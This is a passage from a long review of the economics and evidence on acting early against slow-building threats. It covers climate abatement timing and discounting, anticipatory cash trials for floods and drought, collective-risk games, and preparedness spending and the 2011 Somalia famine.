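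Grübler and Messner tested how much technological learning affects when to cut emissions. They used a detailed model of the energy system with a limit of 550 ppm. With technology that never improved and a 7 percent discount rate, the model produced almost the same emissions path to 2030 as Wigley and his co-authors had found. Grübler and Messner then let costs fall as companies installed more equipment. This lowered emissions over the next few decades by about as much as reducing the discount rate from 5 to 3 percent with fixed technology.

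Learning had a larger effect on the eventual cost. With fixed technology, the carbon price needed to meet the limit rose from $10 a ton in 2000 to about $1,200 by the end of the century, but with learning it levelled off at about $500. A model in which technology improves on a preset schedule misses this benefit, because its cheapest plan is to wait for new equipment to become competitive, which happens in the model even if nobody buys the expensive early versions.

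Even so, the path remained gradual when learning was included. For 550 ppm, emissions could rise until about 2030 and needed to fall substantially only after 2050. Grübler and Messner concluded that action had to start at once, by which they meant mainly research, demonstration projects and small early markets. They preferred these to crash programmes, citing the failures of fast breeder reactors and synthetic fuels.

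Tol (1998), in *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement*, adds that learning can also favour delay. Early cuts make later cuts cheaper, which is a reason to leave more of the cuts until later. In his numerical examples, learning usually increased the optimal size of early cuts, but a strong enough learning effect reduced it.

Waiting for better technology also makes more sense for one country than for all of them. *On the Optimal Timing of Reductions of CO2 Emissions* (de Groot, 2001), a survey of the debate, argues that a small country can wait for others to develop a technology and then buy it, but the world as a whole can't because there is nobody else to develop it. Each country has some reason to hold back, and if all of them do, the technology improves more slowly for everyone.

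### How much the future should count

Economists mark down future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage called the *discount rate*. In 2006, Nicholas Stern's review for the British government called for strong, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale replied that this conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate.

Both economists used the formula r = δ + ηg. Here r is the discount rate, δ is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η (γ in Gollier's condition) is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, which gives 5.5 percent when growth is 2 percent.

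Preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $25 today at Stern's discount rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's rate of 5.5 percent. Few measures against a danger a century away can pass a cost-benefit test at the higher rate.

Stern argued on ethical grounds that there is no good reason to value people less because they are born later, apart from the small chance that humanity will no longer exist. Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn and the choices they make. If other investments pay 5.5 percent, a society that invests in a climate project returning 2 percent leaves its descendants poorer than they could have been. This argument is strong if the money would otherwise go into those investments and the proceeds would reach the people harmed, but no institution exists to guarantee that over a century.

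The dispute over the discount rate matters more for choosing a limit than for choosing a path to one. In Ha-Duong and colleagues' high-inertia calculations, raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent lowers the best emissions cut in 2020 by only three or four percentage points, while raising the limit from 450 to 550 ppm lowers it by 16 or 17. With a fixed limit, discounting affects only the timing of spending. When economists weigh the cost of cuts against the damage from warming, discounting also reduces the value placed on future damage. This is why the best policy hardly departs from business as usual in results that de Groot reports.

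Discounting also affects whether later generations will keep to the plan. Tol shows that the cheapest path usually leaves them with higher costs relative to their income, which would give them a reason to relax the limit their predecessors set. The earlier generation could leave them money as compensation, but nothing would stop them from taking it and relaxing the limit anyway. Tol's alternative is a path on which each generation pays the same share of its income. It requires larger cuts in the first decades, though the cuts still grow over time as technology improves.

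### How delay raises peak warming

The cost models estimate how much more it costs to meet a given limit if action is delayed. One can also estimate how much extra warming a delay causes if the later effort stays the same. This is easier to calculate, because the peak warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to all the carbon people have ever emitted.

By 2010 people had emitted about 540 billion tons of carbon. They were adding 10 billion tons a year, and that rate was growing by almost 2 percent annually. If emissions start at E and fall by a constant fraction s each year, future emissions add up to about E/s. With a decline of 2.2 percent a year from 2010, people would therefore have emitted about another 460 billion tons, for a total of one trillion. If a trillion tons causes 2°C of warming, which is within the range of scientific estimates, warming would have peaked at that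 level.

If emissions had grown at the same pace for five more years before starting the same 2.2 percent decline, the total would be about 1.1 trillion tons and the peak 2.2°C. Each year of delay adds about 0.04°C to the peak, roughly twice the planet's yearly warming in recent decades. People who judge the urgency by observed warming will therefore underestimate how fast the eventual peak is rising.

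After a delay, emissions have to fall faster to keep peak warming at 2°C. In this example, the necessary rate rises from 2.2 percent a year to 2.7 percent after a five-year delay and 6.7 percent after a 20-year delay. The increase is slow at first and then very steep, much like the jump in adjustment costs for the 450 ppm limit. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. If companies and governments use it to develop cheap alternatives, they may make the faster decline possible, but merely postponing action doesn't make it any easier.

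### The planner in the model

Tol points out that the cheapest path in these models assumes a single decision-maker who looks many decades ahead and carries out the plan. In the model, a world that waits until 2020 then starts cutting emissions immediately and as cheaply as possible. A real government that has postponed cuts once may do so again. If it does, the main cost of delay would be the damage from missing the limit, which models leave out when they count only the cost of cutting emissions.

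The same idealisation makes early action look better than it would be in practice, because the planner never subsidises the wrong technology. Real governments may commit to an inferior one too soon, a risk that the IPCC lists among the arguments for a modest start. It is also hard to model all the ways investments depend on each other. For example, a new road attracts houses and factories that can keep people driving for a century, and the IPCC notes that the models of the time did not represent such links.

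Finally, the modeller decides in advance how expensive it will be to cut emissions quickly. Ha-Duong and his co-authors had reasons for setting D at 50 years, but their finding that delay is costly depends on that choice. Lecocq and colleagues report that the cost of delay becomes negligible when equipment lasts less than ten years. In 1997 nobody could measure how quickly the whole world could give up fossil fuels, because there had been no worldwide attempt to do so.

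## Field trials and laboratory games on early action

Aid agencies face a smaller question about timing than climate modellers do and can test the answers in field trials. Relief money usually arrives after a disaster, often months later. Over the past decade, several agencies have tried *anticipatory action*, in which they decide in advance who will receive help and release the money once a forecast crosses a set threshold.

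Most of the main studies compare early money with money that came later, which isolates the value of speed. The 2020 study from Bangladesh compares early money with none, so its results mix the value of speed with the value of the cash itself. The early money also didn't always arrive before the shock.

| Place and hazard | How households were sorted | When early cash arrived | Comparison group |
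|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, floods, 2022 | At random, by village | From two days after the flood peak | Same sum, about six weeks after the peak |
| Bangladesh, floods, 2024 | At random, by village | Two days before the peak | Same sum, one or two months after the peak |
| Northeast Nigeria, floods, 2022 | At random | Before the peak | Cash after the peak, in November |
| Niger, drought, 2022 | At random | After the rains failed, before the hungry season | Cash during the hungry season, or smaller payments through the year |
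| Bangladesh, floods, 2020 | By whether they had a working account with one mobile-money company | About a week before the local peak, on average | No cash |

### Early and late cash in floods

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with the United Nations' World Food Programme, provides the most detailed evidence on timing. The researchers assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to trial groups. In the first round, they surveyed about 2,200 households in Nepal and 4,700 in Bangladesh. Every household received a flood warning and a single payment, worth $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh.

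At the first survey, only the early villages had received their money. Their households averaged 1.1 points, or 2.4 percent, higher on a food consumption score, which measures how often a household eats different kinds of food. The share of households with an "acceptable" diet was 4.2 percentage points higher, mainly because more of them ate meat. Symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.10 standard deviations lower, and life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher. In Bangladesh, households with early money had also borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more.

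Once the late villages had also received their money, the differences in diet and mental health disappeared. At the last survey, three months after the peak in Bangladesh and eight months after it in Nepal, the researchers found no lasting effect on spending, assets, farming or migration. The only remaining difference was that Bangladeshi households that received money early were slightly less likely to skimp on food.

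This convergence could mean that late cash helped as much as early cash, or that the early benefit faded and the late cash did little. In Bangladesh, the early benefit had not faded by the second survey. About six weeks after their payment, the early villages scored 2.2 points higher on food than villages that had still received nothing.

Christian and his co-authors call this a pure gain, since the early villages did better at first and no worse later. In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, a review for the charity Mercy Corps, Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) reply that the total gain may be "modest at best" because the late villages caught up so quickly. Both readings fit the data. Early cash gave families some weeks of slightly better food and less distress with no visible harm later, which matters a good deal to a hungry family but doesn't change its prospects. The late payments in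 this trial also came faster than ordinary relief, which often takes two or three months, so in practice the gain could last longer.

The trial is stronger evidence for sending cash quickly than for sending it before the flood peaks. Diets improved more in Nepal, where nearly all the early cash arrived after the peak, than in Bangladesh, where it arrived before. But the payment in Nepal was also almost three times as large, so the comparison doesn't show which timing is better.

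In northeast Nigeria the early payment was much larger, at $400. The International Rescue Committee, the charity that ran the trial, reports in its brief *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) that households given cash before the flood resorted less to harmful ways of coping, took more precautions and invested more in productive assets than those given it after the peak. Humphrey and Kurtz add that the early recipients reinforced shelters, moved assets to safety and prepared to leave. But the two groups did not differ significantly in food consumption, spending or wellbeing.

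The timing of the survey may explain some of these null results. According to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, the late group received its cash in early November 2022, about two months behind schedule. It had therefore had the money for about a month when the final survey took place in early to mid-December. In Nepal and Bangladesh, too, the advantage in diet had disappeared by that stage, and only an earlier survey had detected it.

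Humphrey and Kurtz suggest that early cash protects livelihoods when a shock threatens severe losses, and otherwise works simply as faster relief. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the trials were not designed to test it. Nigeria and Bangladesh differed in the severity of the threat, but also in the size of the payment, which was about ten times as large in Nigeria. A trial in Somalia, which they also describe, isolated the effect of the size of each payment. Before a forecast drought, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization gave randomly chosen households either $210 at once or $70 a month for three months. Both improved food security, but only the lump sum significantly reduced livestock losses in the short term. Herders need a lot of money at once to stockpile fodder or move their animals.

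### Cash before the flood peak

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, studied a larger operation in Bangladesh during the severe floods of 2020. The World Food Programme sent 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna River enough money for about two weeks of food. The article describes the cash as arriving five days before the flood peak, but the timing varied. More than half the households received it on 14 July, but some did not get it until 30 July. On average it arrived seven days before the water peaked in the household's own area, though a few households received it after the peak.

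There was no time to organise a randomised trial, so the researchers compared households the agency had selected for payment with households on the same lists that got nothing. The agency could not pay the second group because they had no working account with bKash, the only mobile-money company it had signed up. The survey covered 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 that were not.

Ten to 12 weeks later, 84 percent of paid households with children said the children had eaten at least three meals the day before, compared with 80 percent of unpaid ones. Life satisfaction was about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale, from a base of 2. Before the flood peaked, 21 percent of paid households had moved their livestock to safety, compared with 17 percent of unpaid ones, and paid households lost about a tenth fewer animals. In a later survey, 29 percent of unpaid households recalled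 an adult going at least one whole day without food during the flood. The rate was 62 percent lower among paid households.

The researchers found no significant effect on adult diets, borrowing, money from relatives or hours of paid work. After five months the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, but adults in households that had been paid were eating noticeably better. This late effect is hard to explain, and it comes from a smaller survey of about 1,400 households in areas that may have flooded less, so it deserves less weight.

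Households with a working account may differ from those without one in ways that affect how they cope with a flood. Paid households had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on income or assets before the flood. Some households may also have reactivated a dormant account in time to qualify. When the researchers looked only at households paid on the first day, who had no time to do this, the results hardly changed. That makes the finding more credible, but still weaker than a result from a randomised trial.

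The study also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of information. Only 60 percent of unpaid households remembered receiving any early warning, and people may have taken an unexpected payment from an aid agency as a sign that a serious flood was coming. The article acknowledges that the study cannot show that cash before the flood does more good than the same cash soon after. Its best evidence for paying earlier is the evacuated livestock, because money that arrives after the flood peaks comes too late to help move animals.

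### A drought with months of notice

A drought in Niger is closer to a slow-building threat, because the rains fail months before people go hungry. The harvest comes in the autumn, stores run low the following spring, and hunger is worst between June and September. The government's pilot scheme acts early in the sense that it pays households after the rains fail but before most of the harm. It uses a satellite-based index to estimate whether crops have had enough water, and payments start if the index is 10 percent below its long-term median when the growing season ends. According to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*, the index first crossed that threshold in November 2021, and 15,400 households received monthly payments from March 2022, three to five months before ordinary aid would have reached them.

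*The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) compared large payments before the hungry season with a traditional response during it and with smaller payments throughout the year. *What is the value of early response?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2022), the registered plan for a Sahel trial with the same three groups, called for 160 to 180 villages and 4,000 to 4,500 households per country. Households in every group would receive the same total payment, worth about 10 to 15 percent of their yearly consumption.

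Early payments improved economic welfare and psychological wellbeing more than traditional aid did over the periods before and during the hungry season combined. *Le plus tôt, le mieux?*, the researchers' French slides (Pople, Premand and colleagues), shows a trade-off within this result. Compared with households given traditional aid, those paid early ate better before the hungry season and worse during it, but the gain tended to be larger than the loss. The groups were alike after the season and still alike nine months later. Early money changed when people borrowed but had no discernible effect on their livelihoods.

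An earlier trial in Niger shows that an early start can fail. In *Findings from a cluster randomised trial of unconditional cash transfers in Niger*, Sibson, Grijalva-Eternod and colleagues (2018) report randomly dividing 39 villages into two groups. The poorest households, about 2,000 in all, each received £144, either in four monthly payments from June or in six smaller ones from April. Mothers and small children in both groups also received extra food from June. The early group had better access to food in April and May, but by the end of the season its children were about as likely to be acutely malnourished as those in the late group. Their odds were 1.09 times those of the late group (95 percent confidence interval 0.77 to 1.55).

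Cases of fever and malaria had risen in both groups, and cash for food does little against disease. The early group also received the same total in smaller payments, so the trial changed both the timing and the size of payments. Trenouth, Grijalva-Eternod and colleagues (2022), in *Cost and cost-efficiency of unconditional cash transfers in Tahoua, Niger*, found that the later schedule cost less to run for each unit of aid. Together with the evidence on lump sums in Somalia, these findings suggest that agencies gain little by starting sooner if they split the same budget into smaller payments.

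Even with long notice, the right action is not always obvious. Humphrey and Kurtz describe herders in Somalia who, during the drought that began in 2021, knew the forecasts but often hesitated to sell animals or move. Selling would have locked in a loss if the rains had improved, and moving could have taken them into areas of fighting. They were weighing the option value of waiting against the risk of losing the herd, much as Pindyck's government weighs a pollution policy.

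Early cash is easier to justify than most early action in one respect. If a flood forecast proves wrong, the money still goes to poor people, who mostly spend it on food, so a false alarm wastes far less than fitting scrubbers for a pollutant that turns out to be harmless. The Nepal and Bangladesh trial also left out the cost of sending money to the wrong places, because the researchers chose the recipients in both groups before the flood.

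### Paying into a common fund

The households in these trials received money, but preventing a slow-building threat usually requires people to give up money and trust others to do the same. Economists and biologists study this problem in the laboratory with collective-risk games.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost all their remaining money with a probability the players knew from the start.

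| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average outcome for a player who pays nothing, if the group fails | Outcome for a player who pays a fair share of €20, if the group succeeds | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, the groups that failed acted sensibly, since prevention cost more than the expected loss. At 90 percent, half the groups still failed, although success would have left the average player with five times as much. People were therefore more willing to pay in advance when the risk was high and well understood, but they often still paid too little.

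A euro counted the same in the first round as in the tenth, so paying early mattered only for its effect on the other players. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues studied this effect in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011), using the same target and a 50 percent risk. They fixed the payments in the first three rounds. In some groups, every player had to pay €2 a round. In others, half the players had to pay €4 a round and half paid nothing, which left them with €28 and €40 respectively when free choice began.

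Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal ones. When players could also announce how much they intended to pay, seven equal groups and six unequal groups succeeded, although the promises were not binding. In successful unequal groups, the richer players tended to raise their payments soon after they were free to choose. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign some rich players to be generous early, and groups that were going to cooperate anyway may have started sooner.

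The equal groups also did better than Milinski's groups had at the same 50 percent risk. The compulsory start may have helped by putting every group on course for the target. But the two experiments used different students, and with ten groups in each, the difference could be due to chance.

In both games the players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) made this amount uncertain for some groups. Groups of ten paid in chips, the more expensive of which cost €1 each, and every player lost €15 if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

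The two versions create very different incentives. If the group has paid 149 chips and needs 150, one more chip costs a player €1 and saves that player €15. If the threshold is uncertain, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the ten players together but only about 15 cents to the player who pays €1 for it, so each player does better by leaving it to someone else.

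Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. In groups that did not know it, payments collapsed and disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in another version could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. So a group can prevent a disaster without knowing how bad it would be, but cooperation can break down if people don't know where the danger begins, even when they all accept that it is real.

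Delaying the benefits has a similar effect. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet and colleagues (2013) promised groups a reward for reaching the target. The reward arrived the next day, several weeks later or, as newly planted trees, over several decades. Every group promised the trees missed the target, and that version most resembles cutting emissions to limit climate change.

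### A simulation in which early payment wins

In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018) used computer simulations and reached a more hopeful result about uncertainty. Pairs of simulated players decide how much to pay over up to four rounds. The more they have paid so far, the lower the chance of a disaster. If one strikes, they lose a fraction of whatever they have left. Strategies that leave a player richer spread through the simulated population, with small random changes. Depending on the version, disaster can strike in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in one round chosen at random.

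Waiting succeeded only if players knew by when they had to pay and their payments could eliminate the danger. Otherwise, strategies of paying early did better, especially if the timing was uncertain or losses could recur. This held even when players had unequal wealth and when a disaster took only part of it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A player has €10 and faces a 50 percent chance of losing half of it in each of two rounds. Paying €2 at the start of either round removes the risk for that round and any later one. Paying at once leaves €8, while waiting until the second round leaves €5.50 on average, because the player may lose half the money in the first. If the player knows that only the second round is dangerous, paying at either time leaves €8, and waiting gives the other player a chance to pay first.

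This result can be reconciled with Barrett and Dannenberg's because the two studies concern different kinds of uncertainty. Players in the simulation don't know when disaster will strike, which makes waiting dangerous for the person who waits, whereas players in the laboratory don't know how much prevention is enough, which makes each payment less valuable to the person who pays. The simulated groups also have only two members, so a player gets half of the benefit of each payment, compared with a tenth in a group of ten.

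In reports the journal published, reviewers raised several objections to the first draft. One doubted that such simulations can predict how people behave, and pointed to an earlier simulation whose conclusions had failed when researchers tried them on real players. This reviewer thought most people already accept that acting quickly is right, and saw how to get groups to do it as the open question. The reviewer wanted the researchers to run the same game with human volunteers.

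Another reviewer asked whether the model was meant to describe what people do or to find which behaviour benefits them most. As a description, it has trouble explaining why most countries did so little about climate change. The second reading is easier to defend. The simulation shows that paying early can be in a player's own interest under certain rules, but it gives no reason to expect that players will recognise this or that real threats follow those rules.

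### Misjudging how fast danger builds

People may also wait because they misjudge how a danger accumulates. Suppose a 150-litre bath contains 100 litres of water, the tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 5. If someone who has been opening the tap wider now leaves it at this setting, the water will still rise by 5 litres a minute and overflow in ten minutes. The level stops rising only when the tap runs no faster than the drain, and it falls only when the tap runs slower than the drain.

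Now suppose the tap is stiff. If it takes 10 minutes to turn it down evenly to 5 litres a minute, the bath gains another 25 litres and peaks at 125. If it takes 20 minutes, the bath gains 50 litres and fills exactly to the brim. To avoid an overflow, a person with a tap that stiff has to start turning it when the bath is only two-thirds full.

In *Understanding public complacency about climate change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) tested whether graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology understood that carbon dioxide builds up in the air whenever emissions exceed removal. The students read a short description of the climate, saw a curve in which the amount of the gas in the air rises and gradually levels off, and sketched the emissions that would produce it. Emissions were about twice what oceans and plants removed each year, so they would have to fall until the two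 were equal. Most students instead drew emissions that stayed above removal, which would keep the amount in the air rising.

The students seem to have assumed that emissions should follow the same pattern over time as the amount in the air, so that if the amount levels off, emissions need only level off too. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) found the same mistake in problems about everyday topics in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* and concluded that difficulty with graphs, unfamiliar subject matter and lack of motivation did not explain it.

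Someone who makes this mistake will overestimate the lead time. Waiting for clear harm seems safe to people who think the danger stops growing as soon as they stop adding to it at an increasing rate. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that this misunderstanding, rather than indifference to the future, may explain some of the public's willingness to wait. The sketches show the misunderstanding clearly but not how much it affects votes, since someone can misread a graph and still want early cuts, or read it correctly and think the cuts cost too much.

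### Short notice, familiar hazards and small stakes

The flood trials tested action taken days before or after a peak, and households in the drought trial had a few months' notice. None followed households long enough to show whether a saved animal or an avoided debt left a family better off years later. The trials also tested ways to cope with a shock rather than prevent one.

Everyone involved also knew what a flood does and agreed that hungry people need food. In Bangladesh, forecasters could predict the river accurately because the geography is favourable and decades of investment had gone into measuring the river. That investment was itself a form of early action, one that builds knowledge, and none of the trials tested its value. Where forecasts are less accurate, more of the money goes to places that don't flood, which weakens the case for paying before the shock instead of just after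 it.

The games come closer to prevention because people had to pay for it, but the players had little money at stake and could not lobby for a different target, dispute the odds or profit from the activity that caused the danger. Governments facing a slow-building threat also have decades to negotiate and punish those who don't pay, which most of these players could not do. The laboratory success rates therefore can't be used to forecast how often treaties will succeed.

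## Comparing places and years that acted early or late

Unlike laboratory games, government records cover real disasters and budgets. But governments weren't assigned at random to act early or late, so each comparison has to account for other reasons some places fared better.

### What a dollar of preparation saves

The best-known estimate of the return on preparation comes from the United States. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes for about 3,100 counties. They counted flood control, emergency planning and similar programmes as preparedness, and payments after a disaster as relief. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year, and the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

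Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other times, after allowing for nationwide changes. When preparedness spending over the previous two presidential terms was 1 percent higher, damage in the current term was about 0.105 percent lower. Nationally, that extra 1 percent would have cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 of damage for each dollar spent. The protection also lasts beyond one term. Healy and Malhotra assumed that it declines by 6 percent a year and that money earns 4 percent interest, so each four-year term's savings are worth about two-thirds of the previous term's. The future savings total about $15 per dollar spent.

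That figure is imprecise, since the statistical error in the 0.105 alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. It may also be too high, because governments tend to spend on preparedness after a bad disaster, and a county that has just had a few unusually bad years will usually have better ones next, whatever it spends. When Healy and Malhotra controlled for past damage and relief, the estimated effect shrank by about a fifth. They could not control for everything that changed at the same time as the grants, such as a county's own building rules. They also point out that $15 is an average. If governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less.

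The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) reports savings of $6 per dollar for federal grants since 1995, $11 for adopting up-to-date building codes, and $4 for building above code or strengthening existing buildings and utilities. These figures are projections, whereas Healy and Malhotra used damage that had already happened. They also depend on the value placed on a life. Federal grants against wind damage cost $13.6 billion and should save $70 billion, but $62 billion of that is the value placed on avoided deaths, injuries and trauma. The savings in property, insurance and disruption come to about $8 billion, which is less than the grants cost. Saving lives is a good reason to build storm shelters, but most of the "$5 saved per $1" is not a financial return.

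Ratios can also be too high because the analyst assumes that the disaster will happen. Suppose a hypothetical flood wall costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage in a flood that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. An analyst who treats the flood as certain would calculate a return of $10 per dollar. But the wall's expected benefit is only $100,000 a year, which over 50 years is worth about $1.8 million at a discount rate of 5 percent. At 10 percent, the wall roughly breaks even.

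The National Institute of Building Sciences cites a brewery that spent $11 million on strengthening its buildings just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California and saved $2 billion, a return of about 180 to 1. But the brewery happened to be hit soon after the work, and such stories leave out companies that did the same work and had no earthquake.

Mechler (2016), in *Reviewing estimates of the economic efficiency of disaster risk management*, left out analyses that ignored the probability of a disaster. The remaining 39 had an average benefit-cost ratio of 3.7. Ratios ranged from 0.08 to 50, so some projects cost more than they saved. The average was 4.6 for floods and 3.0 for earthquakes, which are rarer. Mechler also cites a World Bank review which found that staff often did the cost-benefit analysis after the main decisions had been made, so the published ratios may come disproportionately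 from projects that somebody already wanted to build. An average of around four is still a good return, but it applies to familiar hazards whose frequency engineers can estimate from past records.

### Do voters reward preparation?

Healy and Malhotra looked to voting to explain why governments don't prepare more when preparation pays so well. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 a vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. As one would expect, presidents favoured relief. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 that had fallen to about 5 cents, or 1 cent without a firefighting programme that was largely a response to terrorism.

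Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief that went to communities, such as money for clearing debris, won no more votes than spending on preparedness. Voters may therefore be rewarding direct payments rather than late action. Almost all preparedness money went to collective projects, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went to individuals.

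*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. Respondents kept this preference after reading arguments for relief, and said they would favour a governor who had spent more on prevention. In real referendums, measures to prevent disasters passed about as often as other measures.

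Both findings can be true if voters like prevention but don't hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while few people notice a reinforced levee. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. However, people can favour prevention in a survey without giving anything up for it, and interest can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the drop but probably doesn't account for all of it.

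### The 2011 famine in Somalia

The American figures concern sudden hazards, but the disaster in the Horn of Africa in 2010 and 2011 built up over almost a year while forecasters described it.

Oxfam and Save the Children's *A Dangerous Delay* (2012) gives a chronology of the warnings. The first forecasts came in August 2010, when scientists confirmed La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific Ocean that often brings drought to East Africa. In November forecasters predicted poor rains for October to December, and the rains failed completely. In December a regional working group on food security called for "pre-emptive action" to protect livelihoods. On 15 March 2011 the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the American government funds, warned of localised famine in southern Somalia if the spring rains were very poor, which they were. According to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis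 died due to severe food insecurity*, this network and a United Nations unit issued 16 special warnings in all.

Aid agencies began small programmes in late 2010, and some donors increased their funding. But in the first half of 2011 the United Nations appeal for Somalia raised less than in any of the previous three years. Donors sharply increased their contributions only in July, after television crews arrived and the United Nations declared a famine. By then, acute malnutrition in southern Somalia had been above the 15 percent emergency threshold for almost a year. The median rate rose from 16 percent in August 2010 to 25 percent in January 2011 and 36 percent in August 2011.

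According to Oxfam's *Lessons learned can help prevent future disasters and save lives*, many donors wanted proof of a catastrophe before they would pay to prevent one. The United Nations made this worse by basing its November 2010 appeal on surveys from September, before the rains failed, and not allowing for the forecasts. It asked for $530 million for Somalia and did not fully revise the appeal until the end of July, after which the total passed $1 billion. Oxfam and Save the Children also mention officials' fear of wasting money on a false alarm, their weariness with droughts that seemed to come every year, and political reluctance to send aid to Somalia. The two charities were also slow. Oxfam made the crisis an organisation-wide priority only at the end of June, and Save the Children did so in early July.

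The early death toll was far too low. In January 2012 Oxfam and Save the Children cited an estimate of 50,000 to 100,000 deaths from Britain's aid ministry. For *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, Checchi and Robinson (2013) used about 200 household surveys and filled the gaps with a statistical model based on wages, food prices, fighting, epidemics and aid. They then subtracted the deaths they would have expected if food had remained as affordable as before and the related epidemics had not occurred. They estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. That was 4.6 percent of the population of southern and central Somalia and 10 percent of its young children. Two other ways of estimating normal mortality, in which they had less confidence, brought the figure as low as 143,000.

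Deaths rose above normal in October 2010, and by May 2011 there were more than 20,000 excess deaths each month. Agencies that waited for the famine declaration therefore acted too late to prevent over 40,000 excess deaths in May and June alone.

It is much harder to say how many lives an earlier response would have saved. Checchi and Robinson estimated the combined effect of drought, war, high food prices and reduced aid, and did not try to separate these causes. Fighting and restrictions on relief agencies kept the World Food Programme from reaching most of the famine area, and more money in January would not have removed those obstacles. Oxfam and Save the Children argue that early action would have been difficult but not impossible, and that together they reached well over a million people in Somalia.

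The same rains failed in Ethiopia and Kenya as in southern Somalia, which allows a partial comparison. Malnutrition rose steeply in parts of both countries, but deaths did not reach catastrophic levels except among refugees. Ethiopia had spent years building a safety net, which already supported 6.5 million people and could be extended when the drought came. Southern Somalia had nothing similar. But Ethiopia and Kenya also had working governments and no civil war across the affected area, and either difference could explain much of the gap in deaths.

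Early aid can also be cheaper. In Niger in 2005, the World Food Programme's first deliveries, in February, cost $7 per person, and by August deliveries cost $23. The people helped in August were in worse condition, so the two figures aren't for the same help. The comparison also leaves out the cost of responding to forecasts of droughts that never become famines. If only one early response in four were needed, acting early would cost $28 for each person who needed help, $5 more than waiting. The case for acting early would then depend on the lives and livestock it saved.

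### Later droughts in Somalia

Somalia had two more severe droughts in the following decade, the first after rains failed in late 2016 and the second from about 2021 to 2023. The United Nations did not declare a famine in either.

| Period and area | Estimated excess deaths | When aid came |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 to April 2012, southern and central Somalia | 258,000 (143,000 to 273,000, depending on the method) | Mostly after the famine declaration |
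| 2017–2018, whole country | 44,700 (163,800 in a pessimistic scenario) | Earlier than in 2011 |
| 2017–2019, whole country, newer estimate | 79,600 | Earlier than in 2011 |
| January 2022 to June 2024, whole country | 71,100 or 104,700, depending on what counts as normal mortality | Disputed |

The figure of 44,700 comes from Warsame, Frison and Checchi (2023), in *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018*. Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues (2026) used many more surveys to produce the newer estimates in *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024*. They describe the response to the 2017 drought as more proactive than before. Assessments of the response to the next drought are less favourable. In *Dangerous Delay 2*, written during that drought, Oxfam and Save the Children complained that the world was again doing too little, too late.

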